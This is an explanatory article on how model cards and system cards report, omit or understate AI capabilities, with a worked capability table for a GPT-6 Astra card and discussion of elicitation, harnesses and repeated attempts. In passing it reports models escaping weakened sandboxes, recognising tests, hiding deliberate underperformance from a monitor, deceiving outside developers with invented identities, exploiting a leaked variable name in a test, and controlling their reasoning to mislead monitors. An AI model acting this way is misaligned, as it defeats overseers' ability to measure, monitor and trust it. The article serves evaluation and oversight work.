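# Whether model cards and evaluation reports disclose capabilities that were never tested

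## What model cards are and what an untested capability is

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe the model, its purpose, its limits and how the developer tested it. The large AI laboratories publish a longer form, the system card, for their strongest models, which adds safety tests and judgements about risk. Outside testers sometimes publish their own evaluation reports. Below, "report" covers all of these.

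A report can disclose what somebody measured, and it can usefully disclose that nobody measured a certain thing. It cannot disclose a capability that no one tested, because there is no result to disclose. If a report contains no test of circuit design, a reader who concludes that the model can't design a circuit board needs other evidence for that conclusion.

### A short document for a model with one job

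Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one or two pages. They were worried about errors that were discovered only after release. For example, the graduate student Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, which she could not have learned from the documentation.

Mitchell and colleagues' template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect how well the model works), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They wanted developers to choose metrics that suit the intended use, and test data that represent typical use along with some harder cases.

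"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, one of which is a card for a network that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include drawing cartoon smiles on pictures and describing images to blind people, and the card rules out emotion detection. The team measured error rates by age and gender and found, for example, that the network wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than other groups. They also recorded that they had not measured error rates by race or skin type, a known source of trouble in such systems, because no public set of smile photographs carried those labels. Model cards have therefore had a place for what was not tested from the beginning, since a developer who follows the template lists the factors that matter and the factors actually evaluated, and explains any difference.

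The other example is a classifier for toxic comments. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", and some users had noticed. Mitchell and colleagues thought that a card at launch might have helped the team catch such biases earlier. That is plausible, but only if somebody had thought to test those words. The researchers also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside cards.

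This works tolerably when a model has one task, since the list of things that could go wrong with a smile detector is short enough to write out. A general-purpose language model writes code, answers medical questions and operates a web browser, and its users keep finding new things to do with it. "Intended use" therefore excludes very little, and there is no clear limit to the number of factors that matter but go untested. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations, also criticizes the original template on practical grounds, because it does not require a developer to tie each claimed capability to a particular benchmark, prompt and metric, and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

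### From model card to system card

The term "system card" originally had a different meaning. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that would explain how the components of a whole product interact. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that a card for an image classifier alone leaves a lot out, because the same classifier may behave differently in a system that flags harmful content than in one that recommends posts. Meta's pilot covered the ranking of the Instagram feed, and Meta (2023) followed it with 22 more cards for Facebook and Instagram. The intended readers included ordinary users.

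OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2, and a longer one in March 2023 for the language model GPT-4, appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In a footnote, OpenAI credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration, but the GPT-4 card is organised by hazard: disinformation, weapons, cybersecurity, and the possibility that the model might copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe early versions of the model. It stated that the card was "not comprehensive", and that custom fine-tuning (further training by customers) and image capabilities were out of scope.

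Model cards have grown longer since then. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from four developers and counted 124 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude 4. He argues that such documents now make a public case for releasing the model, which requires much more than describing it. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) supports his argument, with separate parts on internal deployment, on evaluations for "High" and "Critical" levels of biological capability, and on threat modelling. Google still uses the name "model card" but divides the material among several documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, Samadi found a short model card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods.

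The developer writes the report, usually with some outside help. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation METR and a group called Frontier Design all tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Readers now include regulators, journalists, researchers and companies choosing a model. Some people review the cards regularly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, goes through each major card and writes up what is new in it, as in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

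Across the 100 model cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), technical categories of information appear more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical categories often appear less than half the time.

### Capability, propensity and the rest

A *capability* is what a model can do under some attainable conditions, whether or not it usually does it. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. A car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour has that capability even when parked, while the speed at which its owner usually drives is like a propensity.

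Capability and propensity are easy to confuse in a table of results. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosure meant to keep a program away from the rest of the computer), and most of the tasks had no solution inside it. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Since Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, the drop almost certainly reflects a change in propensity rather than a reduced ability to get out.

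A *latent capability* is one that a model has but that no test has yet shown. Models do pick up abilities that nobody set out to teach them. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Fable 5.2 became substantially better at controlling physical robots, including on robotics tasks for which it had no explicit training. A skill like this appears in no report until somebody connects the model to a robot.

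"Untested" is a weaker word than "latent". It means only that nobody looked, and the model may well lack the ability.

*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computation or further training. Developers also need to keep a model's refusals from hiding what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The test used a helpful-only version, one with reduced safety training, which performed better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Had Anthropic tested only the public version, a low score might have meant either that the model couldn't do the task or that it refused to.

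### Why a report may be silent or wrong

The simplest reason a model card omits a capability is that nobody tested for it. Sometimes the capability is outside the card's declared scope, as with GPT-4's image abilities. Sometimes the developer has a policy about which dangers to test for. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the capabilities that the company tracks: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to what existed before, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified. Nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy and several others went onto a research list, for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations. Because tracked risks must be measurable, a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure can fall outside the regular tests. OpenAI also removed persuasion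 from the framework, although, as Samadi notes, it had the highest risk score of any category in the earlier GPT-4o card. If a later card has no persuasion score, the gap may reflect OpenAI's choice of categories rather than anything about the model.

A developer may also have run a test and kept the result private. Samadi observes that the evidence that matters most to a release decision often stays inside the company. Outsiders can't distinguish this from the absence of a test. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their own template for the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base, every field under safety evaluations and third-party risk assessment was "N.A." A reader of that card can't tell whether anyone did these assessments. In other cases the result is public but appears in a companion document, such as the separate risk report for Gemini 3 Pro, so it helps to check for such documents before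 concluding that a capability wasn't tested.

The remaining two reasons are more misleading because the report does contain a result, but one that is too low. The testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out the capability. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, points to one test of a model's ability to time harmful actions strategically, where weak elicitation undermined Anthropic's own confidence in the score. The model's behaviour may also hide the capability, for instance because the model recognises a test and acts differently in it. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often said they suspected they were being tested than its other recent models did, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

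### What a success, a failure and a missing test each prove

One success under fair conditions shows that a model can do something, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test missed it. This asymmetry applies to every report, and simple arithmetic can quantify it.

Let *p* be the probability a reader gives, before seeing any test, to the model having some capability. Let *m* be the probability that the test misses the capability if the model does have it. Assume that a model without the capability always fails. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the capability anyway is

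$$P(\text{capability} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)}$$

Start from even odds, *p* = 0.5. A thorough test that would miss the capability one time in ten brings the probability down to about 9%. A weak test that would miss it eight times in ten brings it down only to 44%, which is hardly worth reporting. A missing test behaves like a test that misses every time: *m* is 1, and the probability stays at 50%, where it began. A success, on the same assumptions, takes it to 100% however poor the test was. (The figures are invented, and in practice the trouble is that nobody knows *m*.)

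OpenAI was rightly cautious in reporting one early negative result. After a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a research group, it concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own.

A model may also succeed on a test because it saw the answers in training. OpenAI found 39% of the questions on a law school admission test in GPT-4's training data. It estimated a score of 169 from the remaining questions, higher than the original 163, so memorization had apparently not inflated the result. If the estimate had been much lower, the original score would have shown recall and little about legal reasoning.

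### The case for trusting a broad set of tests

None of this makes any particular untested capability likely. Skills in these models tend to improve together, so a model that scores close to its predecessor on dozens of measured tasks is unlikely to be far ahead on an unmeasured one. Such results lower *p* in the formula before anyone runs the specific test.

Developers reason this way about their most serious thresholds. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 does not reach its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, an ability that nobody can responsibly test directly. It argued largely that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the relevant evaluations and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Sceptical outsiders use the same kind of argument. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz had little confidence that OpenAI's tests would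 detect a new dangerous capability, but he accepted the release because the overall evidence, including users' reactions, suggested that the model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability.

That seems a reasonable way to judge a modest upgrade, but it is weaker when training has been uneven across skills. On a general capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161. Yet Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* judges that Opus 5 could not chain software exploits together as Mythos 5 can, even though Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model. Part of the explanation, he writes, is that Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. In this case, the model was worse at a dangerous skill than its index score suggested, but a developer who trained unusually hard on one skill could produce a model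 that is better at it than its score suggests.

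## Checking which capabilities and model versions were tested

Before weighing any score in a report, a reader can check which capabilities were tested and on which version of the model. The easiest way is to make a table with a row for each capability and columns for whether anyone tested it, on which version, who ran the test and what result they published. Empty cells matter as much as full ones because they show what the report doesn't disclose.

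The rows have to come from outside the report. If they are copied from a card's own table of contents, nearly all of them will be full, since developers mostly write sections about things they tested. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a usable list. Its safety chapter lists fourteen capabilities that could give rise to large-scale risks. Signatories consult the list when they identify a model's risks, but it doesn't by itself oblige them to test every item, so an empty row is not necessarily a breach. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, and a hospital or a bank should add rows of its own.

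### Fourteen rows for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) is a good one to practise on because it is long and its test sections include work by five outside groups. The groups are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI); Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage; SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks; and the security companies Irregular and Gray Swan.

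The table below draws on the card's sections from model safety through the capabilities assessment, and leaves out the safeguards section and the appendices. "No" means those sections contain no dedicated test. Where the version column has only "Astra", OpenAI doesn't specify a checkpoint (a saved state of the model at some point in its training). A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before answering, and a monitor is a second model that checks this reasoning, or the model's actions, for misconduct.

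| Capability in the Code | Tested? | Version | Tester | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offensive cyber | Yes | Astra | OpenAI, Irregular | Working exploits for a browser and an operating-system kernel; 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges solved |
| 2. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Partly: biology | Astra; helpful-only version; pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI, SecureBio | Above OpenAI's threshold on 3 of 4 "High" tests and none of 4 "Critical" tests |
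| 3. Serious infringement of fundamental rights | No | | | |
| 4. Manipulating, persuading, deceiving | Partly: deception | Astra; near-final version | OpenAI, Apollo | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |
| 5. Operating autonomously | Partly: cyber and AI research tasks | Astra | OpenAI, Irregular | Browser exploit in 29 hours, adapted to the official release in 12 more |
| 6. Learning new tasks | No | | | |
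| 7. Long-horizon planning, forecasting, strategising | Partly: long cyberattacks | Astra | Irregular | 9 of 10 attack scenarios solved at least once |
| 8. Reasoning about itself, including recognising tests | Partly: recognising tests | Astra; near-final version | OpenAI, Apollo | Awareness voiced in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks and 50.6% of Apollo's samples at maximum effort |
| 9. Evading human oversight | Yes | Astra | OpenAI, AISI | On instruction, hid deliberate underperformance from a monitor that caught under 11% of cases |
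| 10. Self-replication, self-improvement, changing its own environment | Partly: no dedicated replication test | Astra | OpenAI | Below the "High" threshold for self-improvement |
| 11. Automating AI research | Yes | Astra | OpenAI | 78% on 41 bugs from real experiments |
| 12. Processing several modalities | Partly: text and images | Astra | OpenAI | 55.8% on 322 virology questions, some with images |
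| 13. Using tools and computers | Partly: mostly for safety | Astra, with and without a confirmation policy; safeguarded checkpoint | OpenAI, Gray Swan | Unwanted outcomes in 3.4% of workplace tests, 3.0% with the policy |
| 14. Controlling physical systems | No | | | |

Three rows are empty. The one on physical systems is the hardest to dismiss, because OpenAI names disruption of industrial control systems as one of its catastrophic scenarios for Astra, yet the capabilities assessment describes no test on such a system. For learning new tasks, the closest test is a protein exercise in which Astra received laboratory measurements for about half of a set of mutations and had to predict the rest. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. This seems to be mainly a test of biology, though one could enter it in row 6. On fundamental rights, OpenAI measured whether Astra responds safely to hateful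 requests, which reveals little about how well a version that didn't refuse could carry out, say, mass surveillance.

The rows marked "partly" are easier to misread, because a hurried reader will count them as tested. Row 2 names biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses the results as indicators for both biology and chemistry, so chemistry has no test of its own, and the capabilities assessment contains no nuclear or radiological test. In row 4, deception has several tests and persuasion has none, which fits OpenAI's earlier decision to drop persuasion from the dangers it tracks. It is better to split rows like these so that a good test of one capability isn't counted as a test of the others.

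Some of the numbers also measure something other than what their row covers. The workplace tests in row 13 count unauthorized purchases, leaked data and similar accidents. A low count is a good sign about Astra's propensities, but it doesn't measure how skilfully Astra operates a computer.

A propensity test can still demonstrate a capability when the model misbehaves. AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that appeared to have left internet access on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited the behaviour more explicitly. Astra's actions included writing malicious code for an outside project and inventing identities to deceive that project's developers. This belongs in row 4 as evidence that Astra can plan such a deception. It is weaker evidence that the deception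 would work, because other language models simulated all the tool responses and Astra often considered that the environment might be fake.

### Which version the testers had

Developers make many versions of a model, which differ in their tools, safeguards and further training. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines "model" to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced version, the most advanced version with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A reader can look for each of these in the version column.

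OpenAI does fairly well on this count. It ran many of the tests without its production safeguards, used a helpful-only version for the most serious biological questions, and repeated the workplace tests with the instructions that users get by default. Instructions can change the results enough to alter a reader's view of the product. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% when it was given a policy on when to stop and ask for approval.

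Pre-release testers often receive a checkpoint that isn't the final one. SecureBio had pre-release checkpoints of Astra, and Apollo had one that the card describes as near-final and representative, though outsiders can't verify that it was representative. The difference is probably small for general knowledge, but some abilities change late in training. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its own chain of thought, which could help it mislead a monitor, grew especially during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Tests on a checkpoint from early in that stage would have understated this ability.

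Model cards can also label results with the wrong model's name. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and two days later corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic explains in its September card for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A cybersecurity score for Mythos therefore shows what the underlying model can do, not what a Fable customer will normally get.

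A card's scores can change after publication, so it helps to record the date of the version read and check the change log. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on its health benchmarks nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the original runs. It also cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so a rise in scores from one card to the next may partly reflect a change in what OpenAI measured.

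The tester column needs a note on time and access, because an entry that read only "Apollo, AISI" would make the outside scrutiny look greater than it was. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. Because the testing period was short and Astra often voiced awareness of being tested, Apollo did not think the low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence either way. AISI reported that it couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra in agentic tasks, where the model acts over many steps.

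### GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger product without a card

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) could find no public safety tests of Pro. OpenAI did publish high scores for Pro on some capability tests at launch. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also led on BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web.

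The two writers inferred from these scores that Pro would also be the best model on a test of practical virology, but had no published result to check this against. They thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI runs classifiers that block dangerous requests. They complained that outsiders had lost a way to follow the most capable system.

They had noticed the problem by accident while preparing a safety evaluation of another company's model. They ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a mistake that cost $6,000, and Pro did noticeably better than they expected. When they looked for an official figure to compare with theirs, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no card either.

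After readers responded, Mahajan and the co-author added a prominent correction. Others had raised the same issue about OpenAI's earlier Pro products, going back at least to o3-pro. Pro seems to be the Thinking model inside software that runs several attempts in parallel and picks the best answer, so it is probably not a separate model. One commenter understood OpenAI's view to be that a model that is safe to release should remain safe inside such software, because the original tests should allow for it.

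OpenAI's own cards are less categorical. Mahajan and the co-author point out that OpenAI ran its biological tests on GPT-5 Pro, on the grounds that parallel computation can raise scores and that the model was already close to the "High" threshold. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.5 says the company evaluates Pro separately in certain cases where the additional computation could materially affect the risks or safeguards. Under a policy like that, a missing test might mean that OpenAI considered testing Pro and judged it unnecessary. The public record doesn't settle whether this happened with GPT-5.4 Pro.

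The argument that Pro needs no tests of its own is reasonable if the tests of the base model used about as much computation as Pro does. A reader can partly check this by looking for the number of attempts behind each score. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports reverse-engineering results for both a single attempt and the best of four. Its experts also let Astra use up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the job) when it attacked the browser and the kernel. Results from repeated attempts or many subagents are some evidence of what a product that runs many attempts in parallel can do. A score from single attempts is much weaker evidence, and in that case the stronger tier should have its own line in the table, marked "not tested".

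A model card can also come out after the model does. In 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users weeks before it published the model card, which eventually filled in some cells.

### Tests without results

A report may mention a test without giving its result. In its biology section, OpenAI refers to previous wet-lab uplift studies, which examine whether a model helps people do real laboratory work. It gives no figures from them there, but adds that further such studies could change its conclusion. The table entry should read "tested, no result given", with a reminder to check earlier cards.

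Developers sometimes disclose behaviours they have seen but not measured. OpenAI noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user in the same coding software communicated with one another, and it states that none of its published measurements capture how readily they do this. The disclosure is still much more useful than silence, because it establishes that the behaviour occurs.

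Comparing a model card with its predecessor shows which tests were dropped. OpenAI retired two older cybersecurity tests because recent models had come close to the maximum score, and replaced them with harder ones. It also replaced two of its three tests of biological design, but reported results from the old tests one last time alongside the new ones. This overlap is good practice because it lets readers connect the two series of results. If a test is dropped without a replacement or an explanation, the row should be empty again.

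### How common the gaps are

Astra's card is better than most reporting. The largest count so far is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice to list what a test report should contain, then automatically applies part of that list to a shared collection of 101,843 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so the tester column would nearly always contain a single name, and often nobody has checked the figure. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups. Differences in set-up probably explain many of these, but readers usually can't find out, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test.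 On measurements that both had reported, third parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%.

With 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, there are about 3.7 million possible pairings, so the collection's 101,843 results cover at most 3% of them. Most of the gaps are harmless. For example, a small arithmetic model doesn't need a virology score. The collection also depends on what people contribute, and it can't include capabilities that have no benchmark. It describes public reporting in general, and the cards for the strongest models may look different.

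In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It finds similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and judges that Anthropic discloses more than they do about test questions that leaked into the training data, even though Anthropic has stopped giving certain details.

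The reviewers' sharpest criticism is about how the card presents a result it does contain. AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and Simula says Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The reviewers read documents and did not test the models, so this is a judgement about presentation. The criticism is still a good reason to fill in the table from the body of a card and not from its summary.

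The same advice applies to Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* accurately reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks (34 against 73, according to the full card). But the full card also reports that flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent. A company that plans to run Astra where it could reach the company's passwords would want that finding in the table.

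### What "complete" measures

Reuel and colleagues also give each benchmark a completeness score, which is the share of fields in their list that have been filled in. The median is 10.7%. The score measures documentation, so a badly designed benchmark could reach 100% if it were described thoroughly. The counts in the *AI Transparency Atlas* have the same limitation, because a card can include a category but provide very little information about it.

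A test can be thoroughly documented without being rigorous, as one that OpenAI retired shows. In each question, the model received five very similar proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. OpenAI describes the number of targets, the similarity of the candidates, the files given to the model and the origin of the 30% threshold, so the test would do well on most checklists. Exactly one candidate in each question was a true binder, which the model wasn't supposed to know. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim checkpoints had worked this out from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true".

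Astra and the helpful-only version both scored 0.0% on that test. If a right answer meant naming the one true binder, guessing would have scored about 20%, so the zeros are a little suspicious, but none of this would lower a completeness score.

High scores need the same care. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI believes that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead broke in with one it recalled from a later year. OpenAI then built a new set from flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. The new set is the better entry for row 1, although it is internal to OpenAI and outsiders can't rerun it.

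## Judging whether a low score shows the model's limit

When a cell in such a table holds a low score, the reader has to decide whether the model or the test was weak. Researchers use the term *elicitation gap* for the difference between what a model scored and what it could have scored with better elicitation. If the gap is large, *m* in the earlier formula for failed tests is also large, meaning the testers would probably have missed the capability even if the model had it.

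### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, with both results published on the same day in September 2026.

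ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, offers its Standard harness to every company's model. Between turns, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the conversation when it grows too long, a step known as compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

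| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

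Astra did far better in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the first at maximum effort, and the run in the second harness cost less.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the cause in July, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra show the same effect.

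Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the purpose. The 62.7% is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do, since OpenAI's customers can switch on the same memory features. (It is still a score on closed games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize doesn't claim more for it.)

Many news stories made a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage did this too. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

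### Prompts and harnesses

Even the wording of a prompt can make a model score below its ability. In 2022, researchers found that language models solved many more arithmetic problems when the prompt included the sentence "Let's think step by step". This became known as zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, where "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. The models hadn't changed, so earlier tests without such a sentence had understated what they could do.

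Something similar happened two years later with a more dangerous skill. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, included exercises on buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo scored an average of 0.05 out of 1 at exploiting these errors. The team concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

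Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the set-up was unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the input that would break the program. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or revise an input that nearly worked. They used a harness called Naptime, which let the model reason at length, look things up in the code, run Python scripts and inspect the program in a debugger. Naptime also checked automatically whether an attack had worked. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten attempts.

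The additional attempts explain only a little of this. With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.20 after twenty attempts, and Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts, because all the solutions so far were partial.

The old set-up had also hidden a large difference between models. With twenty attempts and the original prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo. In Naptime, it scored 0.21 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00. Weaker models had trouble chaining the tools together, so a better harness doesn't raise every score equally. Some also scored lower because they hadn't been told that the task was to exploit a flaw. After Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this to the instructions, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

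Elicitation can also make a score too high. On a second group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 in Naptime, but some of the programs could be crashed in an easy, unintended way. With that flaw removed, it scored 0.55. Glazunov and Brand cautioned that isolated puzzles, which always contain a bug to find, are very different from independent security research. Meta's team was wrong about the score GPT-4 Turbo could reach, but probably right that the model was no great threat at the time.

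In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five recent models in three harnesses. The results did not support Starace's prediction, made before the tests, that stronger models would need less help from the harness. GAIA is a benchmark of practical questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points more in its best harness than in its worst, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect. With those runs counted as wrong answers, the difference was 14 points. For GPT-5.5, it was about 6 points.

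The study has weaknesses. Starace switched reasoning off for every model, and the simplest harness had a different web tool from the other two, so the tools may account for part of the difference in scores. The difference in tools matters less to someone reading a model card, because both the tools and the harness's structure can change a model's score. No harness was best for every model, so a company that runs a rival's model in its own harness may unintentionally understate the rival's capabilities.

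A low score means little unless the report gives the full prompt, the tools, the step limit and what the model could remember between steps. The report should also state whether the testers read the failed attempts, because these may show that the model gave up early or wrote a correct answer in the wrong format, which are problems a user could fix.

### Repeated attempts and more computation

A user who fails once can try again. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts at a task, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is

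$$1-(1-0.05)^{50}\approx 0.92$$

A report that gave only the single-attempt rate would show 5% for something that a persistent user achieves 92% of the time.

This holds only if the user can recognise a success. For an attack on a program that is often easy, because the user can see whether the program crashes. Checking a laboratory procedure might take weeks of work. A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones has to pick one blindly, and the chance of success is back to 5%.

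The attempts must also be independent. Suppose a model always solves 5% of the tasks in a test and never solves the others. It scores 5% whether it gets one attempt at each task or 50. Readers can tell whether more attempts raise the score if the report gives results for, say, one, ten and 50 attempts.

A series of failures can prove very little about a model's limit. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing 50 attempts in a row. If someone then makes 500 attempts with it, the chance of at least one success is 99%. A score of 0% is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

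Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Google DeepMind originally published a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate fairly easily. By mid-2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models one attempt at such tasks.

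Testers can also let a model do more work within each attempt. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum, while in the Provider Adapter harness the effort setting made almost no difference. Glazunov and Brand normally stopped each Naptime attempt after 16 steps. When they allowed 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from about 0.6 to 0.76 on the second group of tests. A report should state the effort setting, the limits on time, steps or text, and whether scores were still rising at the highest setting or limit tested. If they were, the final score partly reflects the testers' resources.

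### Fine-tuning and versions that don't refuse

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike prompts, tools and additional attempts, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. METR (2024) recommends that a test score represent the capabilities people could plausibly reach by enhancing the model after training, partly because a developer might release the weights, somebody might steal them, or the laboratory's own employees might modify the model.

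A report should state whether the testers fine-tuned the model for the task, what examples they used, and whether customers can fine-tune it too. A low score without fine-tuning is more informative about a chatbot that people can use only through the company's website than about a model that anyone can download.

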